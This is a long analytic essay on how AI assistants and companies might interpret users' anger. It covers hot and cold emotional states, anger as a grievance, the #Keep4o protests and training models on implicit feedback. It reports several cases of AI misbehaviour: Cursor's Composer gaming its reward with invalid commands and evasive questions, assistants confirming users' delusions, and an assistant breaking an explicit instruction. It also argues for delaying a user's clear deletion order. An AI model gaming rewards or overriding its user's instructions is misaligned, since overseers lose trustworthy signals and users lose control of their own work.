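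Sharma and colleagues also examined a reward model on 360 invented conversations. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering. In one conversation, a tired user who has not eaten and has a report due asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The reward model gave 0.838 to a list of commands and −0.139 to similar advice that left the choice to the user. The study classifies the commands as disempowering, which seems harsh in this case, because the consequences of being told to eat something and take a ten-minute break will pass, as the user's exhaustion will.

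### The argument for the calm self

Many people think that a person's calm wishes should overrule those formed in a hot state. Loewenstein quotes a version of this idea from Adam Smith, who in 1759 described a man trembling at the height of passion because he is about to break rules that he had resolved to keep "in all his cool hours". The argument has four premises:

1. A hot state makes a person give too much weight to some things and too little to others.
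2. The state will pass, but the consequences of the decision will remain.
3. Once calm, the person will consider everything that matters to them.
4. When a person's wishes conflict, the wish that takes more of what matters to them into account should prevail.

If all four are true, the assistant should do what the developer would want when calm.

Loewenstein's account supports the first premise, at least for intense states. Whether the second holds depends on the case, since some states last for weeks and some consequences last for minutes. The third is the weakest, because calm people can overlook things too.

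The fourth premise is a normative assumption. It is easiest to accept when the person agrees with it even in the hot state, as Smith's trembling man does. Loewenstein describes a former heroin user who rushed out to find the drug while knowing that this was disastrous. Someone who stopped him would be acting on a judgment he already held. The developer may have no such doubts, and if she is convinced in her rage that she should get rid of the project, the assistant needs the fourth premise to justify overruling her.

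### A suicidal wish, a euphoric plan and an angry admission

The argument seems strongest for a suicidal wish, because the crisis may pass and a person who has died cannot reconsider. An assistant should never treat such a wish as an instruction. Sharma and colleagues argue that in an acute crisis, a user's immediate safety should take precedence over their autonomy.

Even here, the third premise is doubtful. Szanto and colleagues (2015) found that people who had attempted suicide were less able than control groups to avoid common decision biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded. They also focused excessively on bad past experiences. Because the study compared different people, it does not show that these difficulties disappear when a crisis ends. The case for protecting someone can rest on the possibility that they will recover and the fact that death is irreversible, but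 it should not depend on their seeing everything clearly once calm. The wish is also evidence that the person is in great pain, and the assistant can respond to that pain at once.

Mania is harder for an assistant to recognise. It is a period of abnormally high mood, energy and confidence that typically lasts a week or more. Suppose a man in this state wants help resigning from his job and putting his savings into a new company. He is cheerful and fluent, and he says he has never thought so clearly. A system that screens for anger or distress will detect neither, and one that treats positive emotion as approval will count his good mood as evidence that it is helping.

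If a man expresses a wish while manic, asking him again tomorrow may not help, because he will probably still be manic. If depression follows, he may then reject every plan, including good ones, so he may not judge any better then. Plans he made while well are more useful, especially if they cover what he wants others to do when he becomes manic.

An assistant can also help prolong such a state. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which users claimed to be prophets or divine beings, the assistant replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the claims grew more elaborate. The researchers do not say that these users were manic, but their study shows that excitement can build during a conversation. The second premise assumes that a hot state will pass, and an assistant that keeps agreeing may delay this.

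Most enthusiasm is not mania, and people need some of it to start anything difficult. If a developer is thrilled by a new programming language and orders the assistant to rewrite everything in it, her excitement is no reason to refuse. But an assistant that would question an equally large order given in anger should question this one too, since the rewrite could destroy just as much work.

The argument may give the wrong answer when someone admits only in anger that a relationship is bad. Suppose a woman says so after every quarrel and insists on all other days that things are fine. If the calm self decides, the assistant should ignore what she says after quarrels. But she may be calm on the other days because she avoids thinking about the relationship or fears what would follow if she admitted the problem. Anger might make her exaggerate, but it might also make her consider something she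 ignores when calm, which is the opposite of what the third premise assumes.

Her specific claims are a better guide than her mood. If she says that her partner reads her messages and keeps her from seeing friends, whether that is true doesn't depend on her mood, and the assistant can ask her about it when she is calm. If she is in danger, it should not wait. Repetition matters too. A complaint that returns after ten quarrels in a year is not a passing thought, though the assistant may have a one-sided picture if she writes to it only when she is angry.

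The assistant can take her admission seriously without sending a break-up message for her that night or giving a verdict on the relationship. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which an assistant called users' partners "toxic" or told users they must leave, without helping them work out what they themselves valued.

### Calm people misjudge what they will want

Calm people also make mistakes about hot states. Loewenstein describes a study by Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most said they wanted to avoid it, but most changed their minds after labour began, and none did so before. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds. A hospital would be cruel to hold these women to the wishes they expressed when calm.

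*Hot-cold empathy gap* describes a similar mistake among smokers. Those who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value smoking at a later session.

It can be hard to tell which state is causing the error. The Decision Lab's *The Empathy Gap* describes an experiment in which people named a price for enduring pain. Those who had just felt a sample of it asked for more than those who had felt it a week earlier or not at all. The Decision Lab concludes that the recent pain influenced the first group's judgment, but the other groups may have asked for too little because they had forgotten the pain or never felt it. Read and van Leeuwen cite a study in which people who had not put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt.

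Read and van Leeuwen suggest instead that the preferences that matter are those a person will have when the consequences arrive. A woman in labour is in pain when the anaesthetic takes effect, so her wish during labour should count. The developer's calm wish should count because she will be calm for most of the months she has to live without her project. This standard explains both cases better than a rule that always favours calm.

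But the standard fails when a decision changes the preferences by which the person later judges it. The users who acted on false beliefs mostly stood by them, and the standard would treat this as a reason to have helped those users. It also gives no answer about suicide, because the person would have no later preferences. An assistant therefore needs to consider how the later wish came about, as well as when the person will have it.

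### Whether to delete the project now

Return to the order to delete the project. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the developer's wish will last. On an invented scale, the deletion is worth 10 to her if it does and costs her 100 if it does not. Waiting a day costs 1. The assistant can delete the project now, or ask her tomorrow and delete it only if she still wants that:

Act now: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23

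Ask tomorrow: 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

Waiting is much better, even though she will probably give the same order tomorrow. If the assistant can undo the deletion, a mistake might cost her only 2:

Act now, with undo: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4

Acting now is then slightly better than waiting. The gain of 10 does not affect the comparison, because she gets it either way if her wish lasts. Asking tomorrow is better whenever the chance that the wish will pass, multiplied by the loss if it does, is greater than the loss from waiting. If those losses are 100 and 1, the assistant should delete the project immediately only if it is more than 99% sure that her wish will last. It doesn't need a precise estimate of how angry she is.

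The calculation assumes that she will give a reliable answer tomorrow. Suppose she is still furious and, if her wish is not going to last, there is a 50% chance that she will confirm the order anyway. Asking tomorrow is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 − 1 = −9, which is better than acting now but worse than leaving the project alone. The assistant would do better to remove the project from her workspace and keep a copy for a month. It could do something similar when waiting would do a lot of harm. If the project is exposing customers' passwords, for example, it can take the project offline at once and leave the deletion for later.

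These numbers don't include the harm of delaying a clear order she gave about her own project. If the assistant delays only angry users, it also penalises them for showing their anger. But even if a calm user's wish has a 0.95 chance of lasting, the expected loss from immediate deletion is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than the loss from waiting. The assistant can therefore apply the same safeguard to everyone who asks for a permanent deletion.

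The developer could also choose the waiting period herself on a calm day, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens because he knew their song would change what he wanted. Unlike Ulysses, she should be able to end the wait early, such as by explaining why the deletion is urgent, because she may not foresee every situation in which she will need to.

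## Grievance: anger as a claim about how one has been treated

By the next morning, the developer may no longer want to delete her project, but the assistant still broke her instruction about the payment settings. She can calm down completely and go on believing that it treated her badly.

"I did not want this" reports a preference, while "You should not have done this to me" accuses someone of breaking a rule or failing in a duty. Srinivasan (2018) uses this contrast in *The Aptness of Anger* to distinguish disappointment from anger. Someone who is merely disappointed by a friend's betrayal wishes the friend hadn't done it, whereas anger implies that the friend shouldn't have.

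An accusation can be false in a way that a dislike can't. If the developer says the assistant broke her instruction, the log might show that she had lifted the ban an hour earlier, but it could hardly disprove that she dislikes the edit. An accusation also warrants an answer, and someone can admit it, explain what happened or dispute it. A better repair would give her what she wanted but leave the accusation unanswered.

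A satisfaction score doesn't record any of this. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes better code, and 90 of 100 users raise their ratings by half a point. It also breaks explicit instructions from the other 10, who lower theirs by three points. The gains add up to 45 points and the losses to 30, so the average rises by 0.15. The company sees an improvement, although 10 users have a new complaint.

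### When an emotion fits

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly, as fear does when the thing feared is dangerous. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have argued that whether an emotion is fitting is a separate question from whether it is good, useful or polite. Olson (2023) gives two of their examples in a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism*. A racist joke may be funny, so that amusement is fitting even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own is admirable for feeling guilty, although guilt does not fit what he did.

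D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it took the developer's insults as a reason to doubt that it had broken her instruction.

Srinivasan offers four conditions for "apt", or fitting, anger, without claiming that the list is complete. Someone must have done a real wrong, and the angry person must know about it, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. Lifelong fury at a friend who lied about enjoying a meal is out of proportion. Someone who gets angry at everything a friend does isn't angry because of a wrong, even if the friend has also lied. The developer seems to meet the first three conditions. Her demand that the assistant never change anything again may be out of proportion, but the assistant still broke the instruction.

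It is less clear whom she should be angry with. If a language model can't owe anyone anything, her anger at the assistant is misdirected. But the company that sold it to her does have duties, so she may still have a real grievance against the company.

Angry people usually believe their own accusations, but not always. One traditional theory holds that to fear something is to judge it dangerous, and to be angry is to judge that someone has done wrong. If so, an assistant could read anger as a sincere statement of that judgment. The standard counterexample is a recalcitrant emotion, which persists even though it conflicts with the person's judgment. For example, a man may know that the spider in his bath is harmless and still be afraid of it. The theory implies that he believes both that the spider is dangerous and that it isn't.

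D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)*, doubt that people with phobias hold the extra belief, because their behaviour as a whole does not support it. For example, a man who avoids a spider may see no need to warn his children about it.

Other philosophers compare emotions to perceptions. A pencil half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. On this view, an emotion gives a person a reason to believe something, but other information can defeat that reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The comparison is imperfect because, as Grzankowski points out in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, there is nothing wrong with seeing a pencil as bent while judging it straight, whereas a person who fears what he judges harmless ought to change one attitude or the other.

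An assistant needs to allow for such cases, but it doesn't need to settle this debate. Grzankowski describes someone who wakes up angry with his partner because of a dream, though he knows his partner did nothing. Similarly, a developer might be furious with the assistant over a server failure she knows it didn't cause. If the company asked whether the assistant had done anything wrong, she would say no, and that answer should normally, but not always, outweigh her tone. For example, the woman who admits only after quarrels that her relationship is bad may judge it more accurately when she is angry than when she is calm.

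### Anger that makes things worse

In 1965, James Baldwin told the Cambridge Union that Black Americans had built their country's wealth without pay. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, agreed that the situation was "dastardly", but warned that Black anger would only lead to a violent confrontation. Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger like Baldwin's generally makes things worse, but argues that this does not settle whether people should be angry.

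She first argues that whether anger is fitting depends on what happened, not on the anger's consequences. An unfaithful lover who says "don't get angry, it will only make me cheat more" has given his partner another reason for anger. She then argues that fitting anger is valuable in itself. Someone can know that an act is unjust without appreciating the injustice, just as they can know that a painting is beautiful without appreciating its beauty. A person who held all the right moral beliefs and always acted on them, but felt nothing about injustice, would be missing something. Anger is also a way of calling on others to recognise the wrong.

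If fitting anger has this value, someone whose anger would do harm faces a real conflict between anger and prudence. Srinivasan says that critics of anger need to justify always putting prudence first, though she does not claim that anger should always take priority. She adds that having to choose between justified anger and one's own interests is a further injustice, which she calls "affective injustice".

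Suppose the developer's typing in capitals makes the assistant so cautious that she loses an afternoon. That gives her a reason to type calmly next time, but it isn't evidence that the assistant respected her instruction. Srinivasan also criticises people who explain anger away by pointing to the angry person's character, because they ask what caused the anger instead of whether she has good reason for it. A company that records only "hostile user, probably tired" does the same, and takes what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude.

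Martha Nussbaum, author of *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), is the best-known opponent of anger. She argues that it always includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. Thomason's review of the book, also titled *Anger and Forgiveness*, describes two "roads" that Nussbaum thinks an angry person can take. On the road of payback, the person imagines that hurting the offender will repair the damage, which Nussbaum calls "magical thinking". On the road of status, the person treats the injury as a loss of rank and tries to push the offender down, which she considers narcissistic. She had already argued in *Transitional Anger* (2015) that anger is irrational in some cases and rests on defective values in others. She accepts one rare kind, "Transition-Anger", in which a person thinks something is outrageous and turns at once to what should be done about it.

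Much of the disagreement is about what angry people want. In *Would Politics Be Better Off Without Anger?*, her review of Nussbaum's book in The Nation, Srinivasan replies that many of them want the wrongdoer to see what he has done. That may hurt him, but only because he comes to share in the pain he caused. *Political Rage and the Value of Valuing* (2023) gives the example of a driver whose anger at someone who cut in front of him disappears when the other driver waves in acknowledgment. It also argues that anger is hostile even when it aims only at recognition, and that a defence of anger has to outweigh this hostility. In *Aptness Isn't Enough*, Paytas (2022) accepts that accurate appraisals of wrongdoing are rational, at least at first sight, but argues that people should abandon anger anyway.

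This dispute matters less than it seems to for someone deciding how to read a complaint. Nussbaum doesn't deny that people suffer wrongs, and she wouldn't object to checking the log. She objects to the wish for payback, which a company can refuse while accepting the accusation. In *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, Díaz and Blatter make a related point about the appeals people make when they express emotions. A child who throws a tantrum because he wants candy for dinner is really angry, but his parents still have no good reason to give it to him.

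### Anger as a way of bargaining

Srinivasan concedes in The Nation that many people confuse misplaced rage with justified anger. *Formidability and the logic of human anger* (Sell, Tooby and Cosmides, 2009) suggests a possible reason from evolutionary psychology. It proposes that anger evolved as a bargaining tactic. People get angry when someone gives too little weight to their welfare, and they threaten to harm that person or withdraw benefits until the person gives it more weight.

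The theory predicts that people with more bargaining power will get angry more easily. Sell and his colleagues found that stronger men, and women who considered themselves attractive, were more prone to anger, felt entitled to better treatment and reported winning more conflicts. A mechanism that evolved to win concessions can still make people feel sincerely wronged, so their anger need not be calculated.

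Anger can be evidence of a wrong despite that origin. Pain is good evidence of injury because it evolved to help animals protect their bodies from injury. Similarly, anger is good evidence of a wrong to the extent that wrongs are what people bargain over. Often they are, since ignoring someone's interests is a common way of wronging them. But anger is less reliable evidence where power is unequal, because powerful people may resent fair treatment and weak people may put up with unfair treatment.

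Suppose half of a company's disputed decisions are unfair to the user. One user, who is used to getting her way, reacts angrily to 90% of the unfair decisions and 60% of the fair ones. Another, who expects little, reacts angrily to 30% of the unfair decisions and 3% of the fair ones.

| User | Likelihood ratio of anger | Probability of a wrong if angry | Probability of a wrong if calm |
|---|---|---|---|
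| Expects a lot | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Expects little | 10 | 91% | 42% |

The second user complains much less often, but when she does get angry, her anger is much better evidence. Her calm is poor evidence that the company has treated her well. So anger is still evidence under the bargaining theory, but the theory gives a reason to think that its value differs from person to person, and that a company that simply counts angry messages will give too much weight to people who feel entitled to a lot.

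The depth of anger doesn't show that it is justified, either. D'Arms and Jacobson defend anger partly by arguing that people have a deep and wide concern with what others do and why they do it. Olson replies that hostility to outsiders may be just as deep and wide. He asks why, if critical reflection can discredit that hostility, it couldn't also discredit anger and the desire to retaliate.

### Is anger evidence of a wrong?

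The case for treating anger as evidence can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anger represents its object as a wrong.
2. People detect wrongs against themselves better than chance.
3. So when someone is angry about an act, the anger is evidence that the act was a wrong.

One objection to the first premise is that people also swear at jammed printers, which can't wrong anyone. D'Arms and Jacobson define emotions such as anger by what they move people to do, and they take the goal of anger to be retaliation. Naar (2021) challenges the wider assumption that an emotion is fitting because it represents its object accurately. The best reply is that anger can be evidence of a wrong without representing one. A fever doesn't represent an infection, but it is evidence of one because infections cause fevers. Similarly, anger is evidence of a wrong if wrongs make people angry more often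 than innocent acts do.

This reply makes the argument depend more on the second premise, which faces an obvious objection: people are biased in their own favour and may feel wronged whenever they lose out, and we have no independent record of wrongs to check them against. But the premise only requires people to do better than chance, not to be right most of the time. They also know things that outsiders don't, such as what they were promised and what they asked for. And some kinds of wrong do leave a record. For example, a company could compare how often samples of forbidden and permitted edits made users angry. The premise is weakest where people disagree about what counts as a wrong, because then there is no agreed wrong for the victim to detect.

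Even if both premises are true, anger may be only modest evidence of a broken instruction. Suppose 2% of an assistant's edits break an instruction, and users get angry at 60% of those and at 5% of the rest. An angry reply then raises the probability of a broken instruction from 2% to about 20%. That is a large increase, but about four out of five angry replies still follow edits that broke no instruction. When anger is the only evidence, it is therefore sensible to check the log to see whether the edit broke one.

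### The removal of GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Many people loved GPT-4o for its warmth, though a sycophantic update had briefly made it notorious that spring. Thousands of people protested its removal online. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints and brought it back as an optional older model.

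*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts on X, published between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described practical dependence on it, 6% did both, and most did neither.

Some users posted about what they had lost. One had named the model Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye", and another had used it as a partner in a creative business. Others made accusations, including one who wrote "I want to be able to pick who I talk to" and called this a basic right that OpenAI had taken away.

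Lai then used lists of words and phrases to test whether posts about losing a choice were also more likely to mention rights, consent or a say in decisions. They were: 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used such language, compared with 14.9% of the others. Expressions of grief and betrayal showed no clear link with loss of choice. Sorting the posts by how strongly they described the loss gives this pattern:

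| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only implicitly | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion, with words such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The jump in the last row is based on 16 posts, and Lai calls it suggestive. The word lists for loss of choice also missed most of the posts that human readers placed in that category. Lai describes the loss of choice as a catalyst that turned private grievances into collective protest, but posts collected at one time can't show what caused what. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on her is already partly complaining about her rights.

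The sample is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. The hashtag attracted people who wanted GPT-4o back, the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate. The study is better evidence of what the protesters were claiming than of how many users agreed with them.

The complaint about notice is the strongest of these claims, because people had built work and daily routines around the model and OpenAI could easily have given a few weeks' warning. Whether the complaint about choice is true depends partly on what subscribers had paid for. A right to keep any model forever is much harder to defend, since a company has to spend money and staff time on every model it runs.

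*Political Rage and the Value of Valuing* suggests another test, whether the anger is part of a wider pattern of caring about something. In its example, a father is delighted when his daughter is happy, worried when she is ill, and angry when a careless doctor puts her at risk. On this account, anger without the gentler emotions is suspect. Many of the #Keep4o posts pass this test because they express gratitude and grief as well as anger. That is reason to believe the users valued the model, but it doesn't show that OpenAI owed them the model.

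OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* had reported it would. In its announcement on 29 January, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It said it had used their feedback to improve the personality and creative abilities of newer models, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

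The 0.1% figure needs careful interpretation because only paying customers could select GPT-4o by then, and most people use ChatGPT for free. The newer models also may not have fully replaced GPT-4o. An OpenAI developer said, according to The Decoder, that nobody can reproduce its character exactly because random factors change a model's personality in every training run.

### What each reading would have recommended

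If OpenAI had read the anger in August as a sign of what users preferred, it would have tried to find out how many shared the preference. It would have surveyed users who had not posted, offered both models and counted who switched back. It would have used the posts about companionship and work to decide which qualities to build into the next model. Once few people chose GPT-4o, it could have retired the model. The reasons OpenAI gave in January mostly follow this reasoning.

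If OpenAI had treated the anger as a passing state, it would have kept GPT-4o running for a month or two and then asked users again. The low usage in January doesn't prove that the feeling had passed, because some users may have left ChatGPT and others may have stopped relying on a model that the company had already removed once. Usage figures alone can't distinguish these people from those who had come to like GPT-5.

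A company that wanted only to calm its users would have done whatever stopped the angry posts. It might have published a sympathetic message, made GPT-5 friendlier and restored the old model until people lost interest. It would have been equally satisfied whether users got an answer or gave up.

To treat the anger as a grievance, OpenAI would have had to check the accusations and reply to them. It would have said whether it should have given notice and whether subscribers had paid for a choice of models. It could have accepted the complaint about notice, rejected any claim to permanent access, and set a retirement date. Lai recommends planning for a model's retirement, with archives, optional access to older models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. The number of people affected matters less for a grievance than for a preference. If OpenAI owed notice to a subscriber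 who had built her business on GPT-4o, it owed her that notice even if hardly anyone else still used the model.

Altman answered part of the grievance in August, when he promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. The January announcement gave users 15 days. Whether that kept the promise depends on how long people needed to move their work or prepare for a loss, not on the share of users who still chose GPT-4o.

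## Feedback: training systems on people's emotional reactions

A company can answer the developer's complaint about the payment settings and also use it to train the next version of the assistant. Researchers use the term implicit feedback for reactions like this, which people give without being asked for a rating. It appeals to companies because users produce it constantly and few press a rating button.

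### From a reaction to a training signal

A training system has to detect the reaction, identify which earlier action it concerns, turn the reaction into a label or score, and update the model. The coding case shows how each step can fail.

Detection fails when a system looks for the wrong signs. The Claude Code filter that Scientific American described misses polite complaints and would flag a developer for writing "this sucks" about a crashed server.

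Suppose an assistant edits the payment settings, and three messages later the user asks which files it changed. It gives her an honest list, and she becomes furious. A training system that attributes her anger to the latest answer will penalize the list instead of the edit. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) assumed that feedback concerns the latest answer when they studied chat logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. Kim and colleagues count a message as pushback whether it concerns the agent's last turn or an earlier one. This catches more complaints, but a training system still has to identify which action caused each one.

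Labels depend on rules that people write. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which examines rewards for coding agents, treats a lone "OK" as neutral and an "OK" followed by use of the result as positive. If a user likes one part of an answer but points out the assistant's error in another, the label is negative. So if the developer wrote "the test passes, but you changed the wrong file", the negative label would apply to the sound repair as well as the forbidden edit. If she wrote "OK" and built on the edit because a release was due, the edit would get a positive label.

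Even when users' reactions are labeled correctly, training on them can reinforce the wrong behavior. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its coding model, Composer. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a test on Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often.

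But Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor changed the scoring to correct both problems. The developer might have welcomed the questions at first, but the model asked them when an edit might lower its score, which is not always when she would want a say.

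Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's cheating is less likely to succeed when real users judge its work. That is plausible when the cheating annoys users and the system records their annoyance. Both of these tricks worked because they kept failures out of the score.

### Learning from faces

Researchers tried to train systems on facial reactions well before chat assistants became common. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) simulated a hand that had to choose a suitable grip for each object. The one user, who was well trained, pressed a button to punish mistakes and followed instructions to be as expressive as possible. One agent received the object and grip as input, while the other received only 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. Over 15 rounds, each with a new object, the first agent needed an average of 623.6 button presses and the second 137.4.

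The second agent had learned to keep switching grips until the user looked pleased. It could not learn which grip suited which object, because it saw neither the grip nor the object. The user was still making every choice, but through facial expressions instead of a button. A coding assistant that worked this way would show the developer one fix after another until she smiled.

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used people's facial expressions to improve a model that draws sketches. In a pilot with 7 people, sketches got higher ratings when people looked content (a correlation of 0.58) and lower ratings when they showed concentration, which included frowning (−0.58). The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and trained the model to draw what it predicted would make people smile more and frown less. When 79 people compared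 sketches without knowing which model had drawn them, they preferred the retrained model's sketches 2,843 times and the original model's 1,770 times.

This is good evidence that the smiles carried information about preferences, because the final test asked people to choose. But many individual smiles were misleading. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing or at their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Such smiles can average out over hundreds of sketches if they are equally common for every sketch.

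*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger study at a science museum in Amsterdam. Visitors trained a character in a version of Super Mario by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The analysis included 498 of the 561 participants. The researchers used TAMER, a method that predicts a person's rewards and chooses actions accordingly. It divides the credit for each key press among recent actions according to how long people usually take to react. For example, if 60% of reactions come one to two seconds after an action, whatever the character did one to two seconds before the key press gets 60% of the credit. This would not help when a reaction comes much later, such as when a developer discovers an edit the next day.

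The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the character, although only the keys did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard comparing them with their friends or family. Afterwards, a neural network tried to tell from two seconds of video around each key press whether the visitor had rewarded or punished the character:

| What visitors experienced | Accuracy |
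|---|---|
| Neither | 66% |
| Told that their expressions would count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Random guessing was right about half the time. When the researchers replaced the recorded key presses with the network's predictions, the character in the first three groups learned only slightly better than it did from random feedback. In the last group, its score reached about 10, compared with about 20 for perfect predictions of reward or punishment.

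These accuracies are probably higher than a camera-based system would achieve with ordinary users. Visitors exaggerated their expressions when they thought the expressions counted. The key presses also determined which moments the network analyzed, so it didn't have to distinguish smiles that were reactions to the game from smiles that weren't.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi, without asking them to teach it or to be expressive. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car, and the participants' pay depended on its score. A neural network then learned to predict these points from face and head movements, without first classifying anyone as happy or angry. This avoids some of the disputes about what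 expressions mean. If people often smile in frustration when the taxi crashes, the network can learn to associate that kind of smile with a crash.

The network ranked the three events better than chance on recordings it had not trained on. In live sessions with 10 new people, the taxi used their reactions to improve its driving and did better than a random driver in 9 sessions. In 7 sessions, it ended up favouring a ranking of the events that would lead to the best driving. The researchers also adapted the network to judge a robot sorting rubbish. Its ranking of eight robot runs, averaged over the participants' reactions, scored 0.70 for agreement with the correct ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

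The experiment worked partly because the researchers knew what the participants wanted. They paid the participants for the taxi's success, which supplied the normative assumption that connects reactions with wants. The developer's frown is harder to label, and she may be frowning at another window, whereas the participants had little to look at except the taxi.

More recent work uses signals that people hardly notice giving. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 online workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. This information raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting their preferences from 55% to 64%. The improvement may not depend on emotion, since people can look longer at an answer because they find it useful or confusing.

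### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Companies can collect text without a camera, and they already have huge amounts of it. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports 101 cases of feedback in 223 conversations. Only 9 were praise. In the rest, users repeated or rephrased a request, pointed out an error with or without correcting it, or asked for something that was missing. Praise may be rare because users gain little from thanking a model, while correcting it may get them a better answer.

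Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two collections. LMSYS comes from a site where people test and compare models, and WildChat from people using a free chatbot for everyday tasks. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Many satisfied users had probably stopped writing by then, so this does not mean that most answers failed.

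Models had trouble finding this feedback. With an improved prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 55% of messages as praise, complaint or neither. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. The earlier method of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, tested on their own data with a different model, found 58 of the 101 cases and raised 76 false alarms. Today's models are much stronger and should do better, but some messages are unclear even to people. If someone asks "Can I make you on my own computer?" after a chatbot has explained how it works, they may be complaining that the explanation was incomplete or asking something new.

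Praise was an especially poor guide to quality in LMSYS. Many users who praised the model were trying to "jailbreak" it, or get it to do something its safety training forbids. They praised it for complying, or to encourage it to go further. Their praise may have accurately reflected what they wanted, but a company that rewarded every praised answer would weaken its own safeguards. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, possibly because users were thanking the model for good answers to clear and difficult questions.

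### Why complaints helped with short questions

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They had the stronger GPT-4o-mini write new answers to random requests and to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. For the second group, it wrote one set without seeing the complaints and another after seeing them. They then trained the small models to imitate these answers. In a further comparison, they used a training method that made praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely.

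The short test, MT-Bench, has 80 questions that people wrote for it. The long one, WildBench, uses more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both tests, but the scales differ. The results for training on WildChat were as follows:

| Training | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, long | Mistral, short | Mistral, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism only | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
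| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints gave the best results on short questions, but on long questions it gave much worse results than ordinary new answers. Training on LMSYS gave the same pattern for Vicuna, but for Mistral the complaints made no difference on short questions.

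One possible explanation is that complaints point to weaknesses that matter more on easy tasks. Another is that long requests usually state what the user wants, while a complaint often adds something the user had not said. Suppose someone asks for a summary and then complains that it has no dates. The new answer includes dates, and the small model learns to add dates to summaries when nobody has asked for them. This may help when a request is vague, but it is unhelpful when the request is precise. A coding assistant that learned to do the same would make changes the developer never requested.

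A separate comparison on LMSYS supports the second explanation. A reward model compared answers written with access to the complaint against answers written without it. It preferred the answers written with the complaint 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint, but 19% of the time when it was given only the original request, apparently because those answers addressed a different request.

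### Studies that report gains

The earlier study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues was more encouraging. They trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised, and a human judge preferred each trained model to its original version in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the original models had only been trained to predict text, so some of the gain may have come simply from training on examples of chatbot answers.

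Later studies started from models that could already chat, or used the feedback differently. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 examples of feedback from WildChat and used them to train a reward model that matched or beat conventional ones. The model improved with feedback from more users, which suggests that individual quirks matter less in a varied group.

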